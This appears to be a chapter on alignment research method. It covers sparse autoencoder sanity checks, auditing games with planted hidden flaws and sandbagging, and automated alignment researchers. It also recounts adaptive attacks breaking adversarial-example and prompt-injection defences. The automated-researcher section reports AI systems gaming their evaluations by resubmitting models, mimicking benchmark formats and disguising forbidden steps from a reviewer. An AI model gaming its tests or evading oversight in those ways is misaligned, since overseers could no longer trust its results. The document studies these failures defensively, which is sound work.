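Some alignment researchers worry that the field drops ideas because nobody can guarantee they will work, even though nobody has shown they will fail. If it turns out that no idea comes with a guarantee, the field would be left with many underdeveloped ideas, each abandoned after somebody found a possible flaw.

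Defenders of early criticism reply that a safety technique will meet surprises in practice, so one that fails at the first surprise will almost certainly fail there. On this view, the importance of a counterexample depends on how many other failures resemble it. They also argue that people often have good evidence from similar cases before any formal experiment. If an idea looks unlikely to work, they think most researchers should ignore it, and perhaps one or two should continue in case everybody else is wrong.

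This reply justifies moving most people off a weak idea, and it keeps some protection against a shared mistake. It is less convincing about evidence from similar cases, because researchers may disagree about which cases are similar, and without an experiment they have no good way to settle the disagreement. As with Lakatos's struggling programmes, somebody also has to make sure one or two people keep working on the idea.

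A related complaint is that researchers may abandon whole directions at the first apparent obstacle. One side imagines two researchers. The first spends months on eliciting latent knowledge, realises that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. The second spends the same months on AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue opposing positions before a judge, and produces small working results. This side argues that the first researcher learned more, because she discovered how hard the problem is.

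The other side answers that no proof rules out partial solutions in either direction. Computer scientists know of no fast method that solves every instance of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, but they can solve some restricted versions quickly. Similarly, even if a worst-case objection to a safety technique holds, a version of the technique may work on the networks people build. This is a good reason to run experiments, but a poor reason to trust the technique on networks outside the range of those experiments.

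### When to stop arguing and build

A team should stop arguing and build something when the remaining disagreement depends on a fact it could check with little effort. In Turner's example, both sides could describe how the network might learn the wrong goal, but they could not learn how often that happens by describing it further.

Demski observes that when a breaker can raise only fiddly technical points, the informal plan has probably held up. The builder should then make the plan more precise, and Christiano regards writing the code as the last step in that process.

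There are good reasons to keep arguing before running an experiment. The objection may concern abilities that current models lack, so an experiment now could give false comfort. Or the first useful experiment may be expensive, and another week of argument would cost little by comparison.

When the team builds the technique, it should keep the counterexample as an open condition by writing down what must be true for the technique to work and the evidence so far. For the baseline in the vault example, the record might look like this.

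| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What must be true | Training on easy questions produces a direct translator |
| Why it may be false | A human simulator fits the same training data equally well |
| Which other proposals share the problem | Methods that train only on human judgments of what the camera shows |
| What evidence would help | Tests in which the experimenters know the true answer but the people who label the data do not |
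| What has to wait | Using the reporter to approve plans that people cannot check |

The last entry lets work continue while preventing anyone from relying on the result. A written condition also makes an objection harder to forget. Iterated amplification is a proposal to train AI on tasks that people break into small, checkable parts. Shah recalled that by about 2016 people were already pointing out that translation between two languages, by people who each know only one of them, was a hard case for the proposal. Christiano remained hopeful until mid-2017 that it would need no big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental additions. He explained that he had been busy with applied work and had not been clear about exactly what safety required.

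Paper criticism has probably gone wrong if the breaker cannot make a vague story more specific when asked, or cannot say what evidence would answer it. Another bad sign is a series of increasingly elaborate repairs to a proposal whose simplest version nobody has tried. The builder can also misuse the game by answering each counterexample with a new assumption. Demski wants a plan to have as few assumptions as possible, because each one is another way for it to fail. Ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to hold, have only about a 60% chance of all holding.

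## First experiments: simple baselines and planted flaws

Once a team has working code, it can run four simple checks before anyone designs an attack on the prototype. The team can test whether the technique does better than a baseline (the simplest existing method for the same job), whether it finds a flaw that the testers know is there, whether it reports none when there is no flaw, and whether it works on held-out data, which its builders did not use during development.

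None of these checks needs a skilled adversary, but researchers can still put them off for a long time if a technique looks impressive on measures designed for it. This happened with sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that attracted great excitement from 2023 onwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers would like to read these numbers, but a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. If x is the list of activations, then

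x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each f is the direction of one concept and each a is the strength of that concept in the current text. Almost all the a's are zero, because a sentence is usually about only a few things.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions:

1. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, z. Its entries are called latents, and most of them are zero.
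2. A decoder gives each latent a direction and adds up the active ones to produce x̂, an approximation of x.
3. Training adjusts both parts to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of latents, and λ sets the balance between them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 latents, 32 times the length of x, for one layer of Google's small Gemma-2-2B model. That is too many to label by hand, so researchers show another language model the texts that activate a latent most strongly, ask it to label what they have in common, and score the label by how well it predicts the latent's activity on other texts.

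This procedure does not check whether the latents match the concepts the model uses. Nobody has a list of those concepts, so researchers mostly measured how closely x̂ matched x, how few latents that took, and how well the labels fitted.

### Two years of promising results

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published an early sparse autoencoder for a very small language model. Cunningham and colleagues reported similar work at about the same time. Some latents had clear meanings, such as Arabic text, DNA sequences or legal terminology.

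In 2024 researchers scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every answer. Researchers also published at least seven new variants between April and December. In a progress update from this period, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and do more basic science on them.

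Researchers rarely compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that sparse autoencoders helped with such tasks and found three encouraging studies, each covering a single example, and two discouraging ones.

### Comparisons with simple probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help build probes that read a concept from a model's activations. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. As baselines, they applied five standard methods, including logistic regression, directly to the activations. They compared these with probes that used a small set of the autoencoders' latents.

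The researchers imagined a practitioner who trains several probes and picks the one that does best on validation data. They then measured on separate test data whether adding autoencoder probes to her options improved her results. This avoids the common error of trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever one happened to do best on the test set.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average performance fell slightly. The autoencoder probes did not help when training examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. They also did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test data differed in kind from the training data. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the prompts were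 translated into French. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

A weak baseline may explain some of the earlier optimism. In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. They took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt and, for a fair comparison, did the same with each raw activation. But that is a poor way to summarise raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the method on 60 datasets:

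| Comparison | Share of datasets on which the autoencoder probe won |
|---|---|
| Both probes read only the end of the prompt | 2.2% |
| Only the autoencoder probe reads the whole prompt | 19.6% |
| Both can read the whole prompt, and the baseline learns which words matter | 8.7% |

The researchers had been too optimistic themselves. One latent appeared to find mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, but the researchers later discovered that logistic regression could do the same. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those the two lead authors had posted a few months earlier.

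Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources, with types of jailbreak the probes had not seen. They expected an autoencoder probe to do better on the unfamiliar examples, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

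Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes that used about 20 autoencoder latents did nearly as well on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data. The team suspected that its autoencoders had been trained on too little chat data, but further training on conversations closed only about half the gap.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the linear probe also benefited from them. By inspecting autoencoder latents, the team had noticed that its harmless prompts included questions while its harmful ones were all instructions. It corrected this and other differences before training any of the final probes.

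The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It described its own probing results as disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the change. Other groups had found similar weaknesses when they used autoencoders to steer a model's output or remove knowledge from it, and there were few convincing successes.

### Untrained networks and random directions

Another kind of baseline tests whether a tool gives impressive results when there is nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, latents from the trained and random versions received similar interpretability scores.

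The latents may still have been meaningful. Language itself has a sparse structure, and a random network may preserve much of it, so the autoencoder could be picking up patterns in the text. Heap and colleagues also found a difference that didn't show up in the standard scores. Latents from later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained networks, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but in random networks they mostly continued to respond to one word or a few.

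Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check in 2023 on one-layer models, and their interpretability scores did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues likewise saw a larger gap between the two in their smallest models. So the early check was sound, but its result did not hold for larger models. A team that scales up a technique should repeat its simple checks at the new size.

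Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In some versions they fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values. In another, the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to stay close to its random starting point. They compared these versions with fully trained autoencoders on four standard measures:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
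|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen version, which matched the trained one on interpretability, is less random than its name suggests. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction unrelated to that starting point. In a space with over 2,000 dimensions, that leaves room for a lot of learning. The table therefore supports the claim that the standard measures are insensitive more strongly than the claim that trained latents are no better than random ones.

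In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 directions of their own, with about 20 active at a time, so they knew which directions an autoencoder should find. They tested four types of autoencoder. When some directions appeared much more often than others, as concepts do in real text, all four types scored about 71% on reconstruction, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, the best type recovered 99.9%, so the method can work under favourable conditions. This test needs no language model, so a team could have run it at the very beginning.

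### Finding unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that critics have been testing sparse autoencoders on the wrong task. Someone building a probe for harmful intent already knows the concept and can supply labelled examples. A probe trained on the raw activations then has an advantage over one trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction, which has lost some of the information.

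In other tasks, researchers are trying to discover the concept. They may want to know which features of a headline attract readers, or which concepts a model represents while it adds two numbers. Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder can produce a list of candidates. Peng and colleagues cite recent successes on both problems and suggest using sparse autoencoders to look for unsuspected biases in models.

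This is a reasonable defence, but discovery needs baselines too. Kantamneni and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder latent to discover that, in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, the AI text was more likely to end in a full stop. They could have reached the same conclusion with an ordinary probe, which responded most to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million words and word fragments of other text. The advantage of sparse autoencoders for discovery may therefore be convenience, which still has some value.

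The results from random networks matter more for auditing a model than for finding patterns in data. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, researchers can test this on new headlines, and it doesn't matter whether the model uses that concept. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model is planning to deceive its users needs the latent to reflect the model's own computation, which a good interpretability score does not establish.

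Researchers had not settled the question by 2026. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted both *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and Peng and colleagues' defence that year. The two papers are compatible, since a tool can help generate guesses even if its standard scores do not show that the guesses are right.

### Would an earlier baseline have helped?

Researchers could have compared sparse autoencoders with simple probes soon after the first results in 2023, because logistic regression is an old method and they had been using probes on neural networks since at least 2016.

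An earlier comparison would probably have given a similar answer. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight variants published between October 2023 and December 2024 on the same model, and found that newer variants were only slightly better for probing, a difference that was not statistically significant. An early comparison might have shifted some of the work on these variants from improving reconstruction to more useful tasks. Smith and colleagues now recommend that change, and speculate that the field has invested too much in the tool.

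However, a poor result in 2023 would have been easy to dismiss, because the first autoencoders were trained on tiny models, which may not represent anything as complex as harmful intent. A test in early 2024, just before researchers committed to scaling up, would have been more convincing. The cost model in "Choosing when the first serious test should come" also favours testing at that point.

An early comparison could have ended useful work on sparse autoencoders only if people had treated a poor result as a reason to abandon them. Probing turned out to be one of their weaker uses, and a funder who stopped all work after that result would have lost the later work on discovery. The researchers who ran the comparisons in 2025 didn't recommend stopping. Smith and colleagues kept the autoencoders for investigating datasets and puzzling behaviour. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*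 called it reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious version, but objected to the belief that current autoencoders were already great.

### Auditing games

Researchers who lack a right answer to check against can create one by planting a flaw themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another team tries to find it. Marks and colleagues built a model for such a game in 2025. Its training taught it to exploit the biases of a reward model, the automatic grader that scores answers during training, and to conceal this aim.

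Sheshadri and colleagues later turned the idea into AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and was further trained not to confess it. Such a benchmark lets a team test a new auditing tool without organising a contest between people.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used planted flaws to test a method that makes a model describe its own faults. They first made nearly 700 altered copies of a base model, each with a known behaviour. One, for example, mentioned tidal pools in every conversation. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any copy describe its own behaviour when asked. Finally, they attached the adapter to models with other planted behaviours that it had not been trained on.

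On AuditBench, an AI investigator equipped with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internal activations. The investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right, so the scoring did not penalise a tool for suggesting nine false flaws alongside a real one.

False alarms are a serious problem for introspection adapters. Shenoy and colleagues report that when a model has no planted behaviour, the adapter tends to report one drawn from its training examples anyway. This is especially severe with the original base model, which is worrying because that case is closest to an ordinary audit, where nobody knows whether there is anything to find.

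Another test suggests how much false alarms reduce a report's value. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had run an auditing game with models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of ability. None of the ten detection methods in that game reliably identified them. The introspection adapter mentioned sandbagging in 33% of its answers about two of these models, but also in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that do not sandbag. If these rates are accurate, one such answer roughly doubles the odds that a model sandbags. If one model in twenty does, an auditor who gets this answer should raise her estimate from 5% to only about 10%. That may justify a closer look, but not a decision to deploy or withdraw the model.

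### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

A planted flaw is usually added to a finished model, whereas a natural one may develop gradually during the original training. Shenoy and colleagues studied this difference in a small experiment with two behaviours, comparing versions added after the adapter was trained with versions already in the base model. With the adapter, the models reported the added behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers, but the existing ones in only 8% and 10%. Without the adapter, they never reported the behaviours in either case.

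A likely explanation is that the adapter learns to report how an altered copy differs from the base model, so it tends to miss anything they share. All the copies would also share a natural flaw from the original training. However, the experiment is only indirect evidence about natural flaws, because the researchers had also planted the "existing" behaviours, just earlier.

Planted flaws are also easier to describe than natural ones, because experimenters need to mark the auditors' answers and so choose faults that fit into a sentence. Shenoy and colleagues tested a version of Marks and colleagues' model that had 52 behaviours serving one hidden aim. The adapter revealed 16 of the behaviours but never the aim. If a natural flaw is a general tendency with many small symptoms, an auditor may similarly find some but fail to connect them.

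In one respect, planted flaws can be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench models are trained not to confess, while a natural flaw such as flattery might be obvious. A tool's score on planted flaws may therefore not be an upper limit on how well it finds natural ones.

A planted-flaw test is most useful as an early check on whether a tool works at all. But the tool's first version may fail because it is too small. With Alibaba's Qwen3 models, Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter described new behaviours 37.7% of the time in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% of the time in one with 14 billion. The variety of training examples mattered too. When trained on one category of planted behaviour, the adapter for the 14-billion-parameter model described only 1.9% of AuditBench behaviours correctly, compared with 10% when trained on five categories.

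A laboratory that tested only the one-category version might have abandoned the idea. It would do better to test at two or three sizes and look for a trend. The adapters improved quickly with scale, which is a reason for patience. New sparse autoencoder designs, however, hardly improved at probing.

### Automated researchers

All these checks become much easier to run when AI systems can propose techniques and carry out the experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results. Each attempt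 took about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

The automated researchers tried to improve their scores on three to five benchmarks per problem. If a method left the model no better on even one of these benchmarks, its overall score was zero, so it could not succeed by exploiting a single test. They knew the names of these benchmarks but could not see the test questions. Chen and colleagues then checked the results in several other ways:

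| Check | What it was meant to catch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden benchmark from another domain or set of scenarios | Methods that fit only the scored benchmarks | The top-ranked method beat the original model on all ten problems |
| Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new conversations | Methods that work only on standard questions | Better than the original model in almost every comparison |
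| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Methods that work only on one small model | The improvement persisted |
| Tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions | Models that are safer only because they are less capable | The reported methods passed |

Chen and colleagues also tried guiding the search with only one benchmark, and the resulting improvement did not generalise. This supports using several different tests from the start.

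The capability check was the weakest because it rejected a method only if a score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of them. Each drop alone could be chance, but the consistency across all ten problems suggests a real decline.

A different experiment had no such independent check on safety. Another automated researcher, built from Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours finding training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. But the automated researcher used Petri scores to guide its search, so this score is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in new situations than the Petri results are for the small models.

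Chen and colleagues also compared the automated researchers with 28 experienced safety researchers, whom they paid to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that the human researchers chose, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because each human idea got one attempt with no chance of repair, while the automated result was the best of about 150. The human results also illustrate how badly a first version can represent an idea, since on three of the seven problems no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

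### What cheap testing does to the date

There is little reason to delay a test that costs a few dollars and takes under an hour. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. Rejecting one version of an idea also does less harm if the automated researcher can repair it and try again the same afternoon.

Some good ideas may still never get a fair test. A 30-minute trial cannot show the value of a method that needs days of training, and short benchmarks will miss a flaw that appears only during long tasks. The search can also be narrow even with many attempts. Of the methods tried against flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another AI model judged novel, scores on the main benchmarks were as good or better. In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power-seeking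 and worse on flattery. A laboratory that automates its early tests might therefore reserve some attempts for unusual ideas and give a few of them longer trials.

Easy testing lets researchers try many techniques, which increases the risk of accepting one that doesn't work. Suppose the automated researchers try 150 useless methods, and each has a 5% chance of passing a noisy test. On average, seven or eight will pass, and the chance that at least one does is over 99.9%. If the laboratory then runs a new, independent test with the same error rate on only the highest-scoring method, that method has a 5% chance of passing. If it runs the new test on all 150 and keeps any method that passes both tests, the chance of keeping at least one useless method is about 31%.

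The laboratory therefore needs to keep at least one good test out of the search and use it late, on very few candidates. A held-out test loses its value when people use it repeatedly to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to examine further, so their final test for the small models was Petri, which had played no part in that choice.

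Automated researchers may also learn to cheat on the tests. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases, the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it formatted its training data like a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. None of the detected cheating produced a winning method. However, the reviewer was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and the 2.4% includes only the cheating it caught. Chen and colleagues warn that a system that optimized more strongly for a high score could manipulate the evaluation itself.

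These results apply to problems that already have good benchmarks. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes between work that people can check by experiment or proof and conceptual work that they can check only by thinking about it. Automated researchers could produce conceptual arguments just as quickly, but people could not check them at that speed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone could still produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. A laboratory could then wrongly conclude that its next model is safe. Human review of conceptual work is due before the laboratory uses it to train or approve that model, however many automated checks the work has passed.

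## Attacking a working method before its results are published

A technique can beat simple baselines and find planted flaws but still fail against an opponent who has studied it. Once a team has a working method and good results, it can attack the method before publishing or leave that to readers. Researchers who defended image classifiers mostly left the hard attacks to others for years, so their field has a long record of the consequences.

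A classifier assigns an image to a category, such as "truck" or "aeroplane". An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier get it wrong. Researchers usually score a defence by its accuracy on such images, limiting how much the attacker may alter them. One common limit, 0.031, lets the attacker change each colour value by about 3% of its range. Many of the tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs.

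### Ten detectors in 2017

Most early attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly failed, so researchers tried to detect these images and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Their re-test followed in May, one to five months after six of those papers came out.

Carlini and Wagner first used a strong attack that ignored the detector, then one designed to evade it. Three of the detectors show the pattern:

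| Detector | Weak attacks it caught | Strong attacks it caught when the attacker ignored it | Result when the attacker targeted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra category for adversarial images (MNIST) | Nearly 100% | 98.5% | Attack succeeded 100% of the time |
| Second network that reads the classifier's inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 99% | 81%, with 28% false alarms | Attack defeated it completely |
| Random changes to the network (MNIST) | 96% | 75% | Attack succeeded 98% of the time |

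Six of the ten methods did much worse than their builders believed, even when the attacker did not know the methods existed. Against targeted attacks, five of the ten gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Some of the original successes came from quirks of the data. One detector worked on MNIST because the pixels around the edge of a handwritten digit are almost always blank, and attacks tended to disturb them. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference between natural and altered images.

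The detector in the table's last row runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first targeted attack on it failed, because the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They worked out why, changed the attack and succeeded 98% of the time. They had to alter CIFAR-10 images about five times as much as without the defence, but the changes were still invisible to people.

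They called this the only defence of the ten that they had not completely broken, and said randomisation was the most promising direction for future work. A team that stopped after the first attack would have overestimated the method. Dropping everything the second attack could beat would also have been a mistake, because it would have discarded the best idea of the ten.

### The ICLR defences of 2018

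In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had accepted for 2018. They broke six completely and one partially. They published these results in February, before the defences were presented at the conference, which opened on 30 April.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy in the re-test |
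|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which recodes each colour value | 50% | 0% |
| The same, combined with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the image before classifying it | Over 60% | 0% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which tries to remove the alteration | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

The rows use different datasets and limits, so figures are comparable only within a row. Three more defences fell to 0%, 5% and 55% accuracy. The ninth, a form of adversarial training by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy, and the attack results did not contradict their claims.

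The seven failures had a common cause. Standard attacks follow the gradient, which shows how to change an image to increase the classifier's error. These defences removed the gradient, randomised it or made it useless, sometimes by accident. The attacks then failed to find adversarial examples that still existed, and the builders wrongly concluded that their defences were strong.

The original results contained warning signs. The thermometer team found that images designed to fool a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while its own attack, which had full access to the defended model, cut it only to 80%. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the better-informed attack was not working properly. Athalye and colleagues list similar signs, such as random guesses that find failures the attack missed, or an attack that sometimes fails even when it can alter the image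 without limit. A team can check for these signs before it submits a paper.

Builders also tended to stop testing when an attack became difficult. The researchers who proposed random resizing and padding dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack that accounted for the randomness and reduced accuracy to zero.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

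Researchers then improved their testing. The share of defences whose builders tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they re-tested for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. One dated from 2018, seven dated from 2019, and the other five were due to appear at ICLR in April 2020, two months after the re-test came out.

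One defence, k-Winners Take All, deliberately disrupts the gradient. Its builders reported 50.0% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training, but accuracy in the re-test was 0.16%. Another team reported that its statistical test detected 71.4% of altered images, but the test detected none from the final attack. The teams behind twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

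The attackers needed no new techniques. Many builders had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence but had not redesigned it for their own. Others had not run their attacks for long enough. For example, k-Winners Take All used 20 to 40 steps and no repeats, while the re-test began with 400 steps.

Complicated defences were especially hard for their builders to judge. One defence combined three networks, four scores and a detector. When Tramèr and colleagues submitted the same unaltered digit to it several times, it misclassified the digit 5–10% of the time by chance. A team could notice this inconsistency on ordinary inputs without running any attack.

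### Why adversarial training survived

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. In Madry and colleagues' version, training looks for network weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)], with δ no larger than ε.

Here x is an image, y its correct label, L the penalty for a wrong answer, δ the alteration and ε the limit on it. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is the training that responds to it. Whenever the weights change, the attack targets the new version. The method was therefore tested against an adaptive attack throughout its development, long before publication.

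This protection depends on using a strong attack during training. The thermometer team also used adversarial training, but with a weaker attack, so its classifier's accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 47% for Madry and colleagues' method without the encoding. The same problem affects language models. Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed collection of known attacks gave little protection against new ones.

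Adversarial training survived in that its builders' claims held up, but an attacker could still fool the classifier on more than half the images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists further drawbacks: the method scales poorly to larger models, does not carry over to other threat models, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Researchers would have dropped adversarial training if they had dropped every defence that an attacker could sometimes beat.

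### Twelve language-model defences

Researchers who defend language models have repeated much of this history. Nasr and colleagues argue that these researchers test their defences less well than image defences were tested a decade ago. Those who do more than reuse old attack prompts typically run general-purpose automated attacks with little computing power. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published stronger attacks on twelve defences, three months after Meta SecAlign and 20 months after StruQ, two methods that train a model to resist injected instructions.

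None of the twelve defences withstood adaptive attacks. Two that rely on wording in the prompt had let through as few as 1% of attacks on a standard test with fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard did best of the four filters, but attacks still got past it 71% of the time.

Attacks on MELON, a defence that compares two runs of the same model, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked and 95% when the attacker did. On a selection of scenarios, human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

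These figures measure whether a determined attacker can win, not how much effort it takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed large computing budgets, and they argue that a barrier is not real security if someone can overcome it with a day on a cluster of processors. That standard is reasonable for a safeguard against serious misuse, but it could undervalue a defence that makes attacks much slower or more expensive. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters which stop unsophisticated attackers are useful as part of a larger defence.

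Nasr and colleagues ask future teams to design attacks for the particular defence and give them enough computing power. They say that neither a good score on a small, fixed set of attacks nor resistance to one automated method should count as evidence of robustness. They also want builders to try to break their own defence by hand, since builders are often best placed to know its weaknesses, and to release their code with an easy way for other people to try the defence. Because automated graders can be wrong about whether an attack worked, they checked their own successful attacks manually.

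### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, attacked its own method before publishing it in 2022. It trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. Paid workers looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the team retrained it on those examples. This roughly doubled the time the workers needed to find another failure.

The team had hoped for a classifier that almost never failed, but the classifier still failed on some randomly sampled text. The team's work did make failures slower to find, which was a real improvement but a much smaller one than it had wanted. The team later added a note to its first report, saying that the tone had been too positive for such weak results. Attacking a method before publication therefore does not guarantee a measured report.

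### Telling a robust method from a weak attack

When an attack finds nothing, either the method is robust or the attack is too weak. In 2022, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way to check the attack. Their binarization test plants a weakness in the defended classifier and measures whether the attack can find it:

1. Take an ordinary image x and the limit ε on how far an attacker may alter it. Make many copies with small random alterations well inside the limit, and at least one with an alteration exactly at the limit.
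2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last. Replace that layer with a simple new one, trained to answer "0" for x and the copies well inside the limit, and "1" for the copies at the limit.
3. Check that the new classifier separates the two groups perfectly. Each copy at the limit is now an adversarial example, because the attacker is allowed to make it and it gets a different answer from x.
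4. Run the original attack on this modified classifier and record whether it finds any adversarial example.
5. Repeat for many images. The share on which the attack succeeds is its score.

The testers also try random guesses. If these succeed about as often as the attack, the planted weakness was too easy to find and the score means little.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test, with a pass mark of 95%, to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences. Eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the defences behind those eleven evaluations, and Zimmermann and colleagues then broke the other two.

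One of these two scored only 4%. Its builders had accidentally let some of the network's internal settings change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 100% and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1%. The other defence came with a detector, which the original attack had ignored. A new attack that accounted for the detector reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

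Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so passing does not prove that an evaluation is sound. In one, the builders had written a correct attack but aimed it at the wrong labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

A low score doesn't invalidate a successful attack, either. Four of the improved attacks broke the defences they targeted but still scored below the pass mark. Others can check an input that makes a method fail, so the strength of the attack only comes into question when it produces no such input.

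The binarization test applies to classifiers, but a red team can use the same reasoning with language models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a positive control, a reference model that the testers know can produce the harmful output. If the red team cannot get that output from the reference model, its failure on a new model is only weak evidence that the new model cannot produce it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

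### What 15,000 failed attacks prove

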